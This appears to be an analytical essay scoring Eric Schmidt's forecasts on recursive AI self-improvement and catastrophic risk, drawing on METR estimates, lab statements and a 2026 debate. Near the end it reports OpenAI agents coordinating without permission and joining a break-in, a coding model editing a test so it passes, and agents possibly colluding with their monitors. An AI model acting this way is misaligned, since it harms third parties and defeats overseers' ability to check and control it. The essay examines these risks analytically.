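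The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

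Faster research is self-improvement only if AI is the cause. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. Using the lower figure of 1.4, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

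Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the company's own numbers are consistent with it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same document was worded with less certainty, and that METR used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

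Figures on who does the work suggest the change was recent. In spring 2026, only one of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate calls for some caution, but the rating method alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

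OpenAI reported a similar trend. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents that fail at about half of these tasks are still very useful, but people have to check their work to find the failures.

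So research has sped up, and Schmidt's November statement *partly held up*, but "this month" is too late. METR found the faster pace from October 2025 onwards, although it thought other factors probably contributed to the gains late that year. Some of what Schmidt described in November 2026 was therefore probably under way in March, when he said self-improvement was not happening yet. He was right in March because he meant a closed loop.

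### Closing the loop

Nobody has shown a closed loop, the point at which Schmidt has proposed unplugging the machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds "We are not there yet". The company still had engineers shipping code, each producing eight times as much per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Sekhon said in August that the technology was far from recursive self-improvement. He thought that AI's help in designing parts of new models was a precursor, and compared it to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines.

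*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) made the sceptic's case in September. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, makes it hard to deny that AI is speeding up research, but it does not settle whether the speed-up will become self-reinforcing.

Whether AI that improves itself does so faster and faster depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability, a lab's research power doubles too. Each doubling will then take less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much research, and more time if it requires more than twice as much, even with AI doing the work. Steam engines helped build better steam engines without setting off this kind of runaway acceleration.

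METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But one year of faster progress is little to extrapolate from, and most of that progress is on tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing which research to do.

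Other people now forecast earlier dates than Schmidt's. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both said in August that recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. Researchers still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

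Schmidt's dates were aggressive when he gave them in April 2025. By the end of 2026, some well-informed people expected superintelligence before his date of April 2031, and Vinyals and Zaremba had given earlier dates for a closed loop than his December 2029.

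## Whether AI could be catastrophic

Schmidt's opinion of the danger changed as much as the dates he forecast. In 2016 he thought AI turned on humanity only in films, and by the end of 2024 he was discussing when to unplug it.

Schmidt often calls the danger "existential risk". The term usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, but at a Wall Street Journal event in London in May 2023 he defined it more loosely, as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". Such a disaster could still leave most of humanity alive and in control of its future.

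His phrase covers three dangers. People could use AI to kill many others, for example by designing a virus. People could lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. Humanity could also die out, which either of the first two dangers might cause but need not. The dangers call for different remedies, since unplugging a company's computers would not stop a terrorist who has his own copy of the model.

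### From the movie department to "extreme risks"

At Columbia University in March 2016, Schmidt argued that computers running amok were the stuff of movies, as Fortune (2016) reported. At the Washington conference in November 2017, he said he would have to cast a question about competing superintelligences "into the movie department". The questioner had also mentioned Elon Musk's warnings that AI would be a disaster for humanity. Schmidt replied, "I don't think that Elon is right at all", and predicted that AI would help people live longer and fight less.

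These remarks were about loss of control and extinction. He did not deny that people could misuse AI, and in the same talk he said a military system that Russia or China had hacked would be worse than no system.

Schmidt repeated this view in May 2018, when he called Musk "exactly wrong" at a technology fair in Paris. He had been more careful that February at the Munich Security Conference, where he said that "movie-inspired death scenarios" were one to two decades away and that people should worry about them later. That forecast covers 2028 to 2038, so it is *untested*. It is also consistent with his 2025 prediction of superintelligence by 2031. The main change by 2025 was in how early he thought people should start worrying.

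In April 2023 Schmidt told ABC News that the industry faced "a reckoning" over how to keep AI from doing harm (Fortune, 2023). In an interview that May, he listed misinformation, new bioweapons and cyberattacks as dangers (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI*, 2023). At Harvard in October he spoke of "extreme risks", which the Harvard Gazette explained as massive loss of life if the leading AI companies had no guardrails. These warnings were mainly about people misusing AI.

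Schmidt returned to loss of control in November 2023, when he told an Axios event that the danger point would come when computers started making their own decisions. He said people in the field had recently thought this was 20 years away, and some now thought it was two to four. He was reporting their belief, and the later date, November 2027, has not passed.

By May 2024 Schmidt was distinguishing between types of AI danger. He told Noema that his informal talks with the Chinese were mostly about biological and cyber threats. He said self-improving AI and interacting agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) posed different threats, which the two sides were not ready to discuss "because we don't understand them".

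### What changed his mind

ChatGPT seems to have been the main cause of Schmidt's change of mind. In the May 2023 interview he called it a watershed and said, "I didn't believe this a year ago". A month earlier he had said that as large language models grow, they show "emergent behavior we don't understand", meaning abilities that nobody designed.

In 2017 Schmidt was already calling AI "essentially magic" and saying that scientists could not explain some of its failures. But he then thought of AI as pattern matching used by a few highly trained specialists, and after ChatGPT anybody could use it. *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his written statement to a Senate forum in late 2023, called the threats "more concerning than I ever thought possible". He told senators that skilled attackers could apparently remove a model's safeguards easily. Cheaper models, many of them open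 source, were only 18 months to two years behind the best ones, so a dangerous ability in the best models would soon be available to almost everybody.

Schmidt's work with Henry Kissinger probably influenced his proposals for managing AI's dangers more than it alarmed him. Their 2021 book warned about AI in nuclear command systems a year before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 he went with Kissinger to China, where they sought Xi Jinping's agreement to a high-level group on AI's dangers. In 2017 Schmidt had said "I never want to use nuclear as a good example", but by 2024 he was freely making nuclear comparisons. He wanted a "no-surprise rule", under which the United States and China would tell each other before training something completely new, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge one another's missile launches. He also expected the most powerful computers to end up on army bases,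 behind barbed wire and machine guns.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reported Schmidt's fear of "Dr. Strangelove scenarios" in which AI makes critical decisions about nuclear weapons. He thought faster decisions would leave people too little time to exercise real control. Even a fairly stupid machine could misread a warning signal, so this danger does not require superintelligence.

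Schmidt's job may also have influenced his early dismissal of the danger as a film plot. He was chairman of Alphabet until early 2018, and in 2017 he said that if anybody invented general intelligence, it would be Alphabet's own DeepMind, so he had good reasons to play down the danger. His interests explain his later alarm less well, because by then he was an investor in Anthropic and other AI companies.

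### Regulating, pausing and unplugging

In 2017 a State Department official asked Schmidt about limits on AI. He said that the industry worried about "premature regulation" and that he didn't know what anybody would regulate yet.

In April 2023, Schmidt still wanted AI companies to agree on guardrails themselves, since few people in government understood the technology. Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI, which Schmidt opposed "because it will simply benefit China", according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023). In the same interview, he said he feared "a race to the bottom" in which companies release systems they do not understand. Voluntary rules are a weak remedy for that, because each company has a reason to break them before its rivals do.

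By October he thought governments would have to lead with regulation. In his Senate statement he proposed capability thresholds. Once a model could do a particular thing, which he did not specify, people should stop and decide how to handle it. This is also a pause, but it depends on what a model can do instead of on a date.

In December 2024, Eric Schmidt told ABC News, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it", as quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. When the interviewer suggested that such a system might resist, Schmidt answered that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, at least metaphorically. Fortune (2024) described this as a call for a kill switch.

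This idea conflicts seriously with what else Schmidt said in the same interview. He expected AI systems to begin doing their own research within a year or two, after which competitors would find it very hard to catch up, and he thought it crucial that America win. But a system would also improve itself by doing AI research, so he was proposing to consider unplugging the kind of system he expected to win the race. If the United States unplugged its system and China did not, China would benefit. He had objected to the pause for the same reason.

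So Schmidt came round to regulation and even to stopping particular systems, but he never accepted that the United States should slow down alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, offers a way out of that problem. The three argued against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a crash programme to build it first, and proposed deterrence instead, as Fortune (2025) reported. They called their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

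1. A country starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anybody else.
2. Its rivals see that they could lose either way. If the project succeeds, that country might dominate them, and if it loses control of the AI, they might suffer along with everybody else.
3. The rivals therefore sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training, and in the last resort they might bomb the data centres.
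4. Each country expects this response, so none of them starts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that states could already threaten one another's AI projects, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. It recommended that governments make this threat more stable by settling in advance which actions would lead to which responses, and by building data centres far from cities. To prevent misuse, it also proposed keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

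The main objection is that a rival may not be able to tell when a country's AI has started improving itself. Self-improvement happens in software, possibly in the same buildings that run chatbots, so it is harder to see than a missile launch. The rival might miss it and fail to act in time, or wrongly suspect it, bomb a harmless data centre and start a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that such a project would be hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centres and many employees, all of them targets for foreign spies. Inspections could also help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

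This reply is more convincing about finding a project than about judging its progress. Even METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up research there, and foreign spies would usually have less information. The speed-up has also been gradual, so there may be no particular day when bombing a data centre looks justified.

### Elections, agents and extinction

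Schmidt's most easily checked warning was about the 2024 elections. At Harvard in October 2023, he said AI fakes would flood elections in India, the United States and Europe, and that the results could be "an unmitigated disaster".

Studies after the elections found much less. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, found that half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, though it had little data on what voters saw. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but the figure is consistent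 with the independent studies.

The forecast failed, even allowing for his "could". Schmidt was right that convincing fakes would cost almost nothing. He seems to have assumed that more fakes would mislead more people, but misinformation was already plentiful, and it mostly appeals to people inclined to believe it.

He did better on cooperating agents. In May 2024 he told Noema that agents belonging to different people would start working together to solve problems and might develop their own language. People would then no longer understand what the agents were doing, which he called "the limit, in my view". He expected this "within five years, not 10", so by May 2029.

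METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another without permission, and that many had joined a break-in at another company. Gardels (2026) compared the incident with Schmidt's forecast in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, and the two are similar. But these agents all came from one company, and investigators could later work out much of what they had done. The forecast has *partly held up*, with less than half the time to its deadline gone.

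Gardels, who interviewed Schmidt in 2024, also made him sound firmer in a 2026 essay than in the published interview. "Pull the plug?" is a question in the interview but advice in the essay. The interview was edited, so the essay may be closer to what Schmidt said aloud.

Humanity's survival so far is too little evidence to score warnings about extinction. Suppose one person in 2023 put the chance of extinction by the end of 2026 at 10% and another put it at 0.1%. Both thought survival likely, at 90% and 99.9%, so survival only slightly favors the second view. Had extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Most extinction arguments also concern machines far more capable than people, which nobody has built. Schmidt has given no probability or date for extinction, and most of his warnings are about less severe harms.

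### His position in 2026

In March 2026, Schmidt defended his view against Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). Soares co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everybody. He said that companies grow AI systems more than they program them, so the systems pick up drives nobody intended. His example was a coding model that edits a test to make it easier to pass. He argued that such drives in a far more capable system could kill people without any malice, as a side effect of whatever the system was pursuing.

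Schmidt replied that this story depended on discoveries that had not happened. He said that today's systems predict the next word and people set their goals, and that one could stop a model from cheating by telling it to do all the steps. Soares said that would work "sometimes", and Schmidt answered, "It will, trust me." Schmidt's assurance was too confident, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents four months later made it look worse.

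Schmidt and Soares agreed that companies cannot test everything before release, and their main disagreement was over how much this matters. Schmidt was fairly relaxed about it because at Google he had seen engineers find mistakes after release and fix them quickly. Soares thought that was fine while AI was less capable than people, but not if companies kept making it smarter. Fixing a product after release is sensible as long as everybody survives the mistakes, and all of Schmidt's experience is with products whose mistakes everybody survived.

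Schmidt also said there was "plenty of evidence" that people could contain a superintelligence, but he did not say what it was. Superintelligence does not exist, so there can be no direct evidence about it, and two years earlier he had said that nobody understood the threats from self-improving AI. His main answer was that AI would control other AI. He had also told Noema this in 2024, reasoning that a new model may have learned things human testers would never think to ask about. That is a good reason to use AI monitors, but agents that can coordinate without permission might also coordinate with their monitors.

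He did accept some red lines. He said the most interesting technical one was self-improvement, at which point humanity would have to decide what to allow. He also said that if AI did not follow human values, "we should stop and regulate it". Yet in an interview that The Singju Post published the same month, he said that no government or single company could stop or control AI's development, and that he was "not suggesting slowing anything down". These statements are compatible if he would stop a particular system but not the industry, though he has not explained who would stop it.

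In that interview he also stood by an earlier remark that the world might need a small disaster, comparable to Chernobyl, before it took the danger seriously. He gave the example of a biological or nuclear attack that AI helped bring about, and stressed that he was not recommending one. He expected American and Chinese leaders to meet after such an event. Since he gave no date, the forecast is *untested*.

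In July he joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in an open letter warning about AI's effects on the economy rather than catastrophe (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company in which Schmidt has invested, called for the leading companies to slow down, and Gardels reported that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed in principle. Amodei wanted the slowdown limited so that China would not gain from it, which is close to Schmidt's old worry. Even so, Amodei was asking for more caution than Schmidt had in March.

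The part of Schmidt's late-November remarks on self-improvement that Mark reproduced doesn't mention unplugging AI. If Schmidt meant that a system was learning without people, and not just that research was faster, then companies have crossed the line he drew in 2024, and the threat of sabotage did not deter them.
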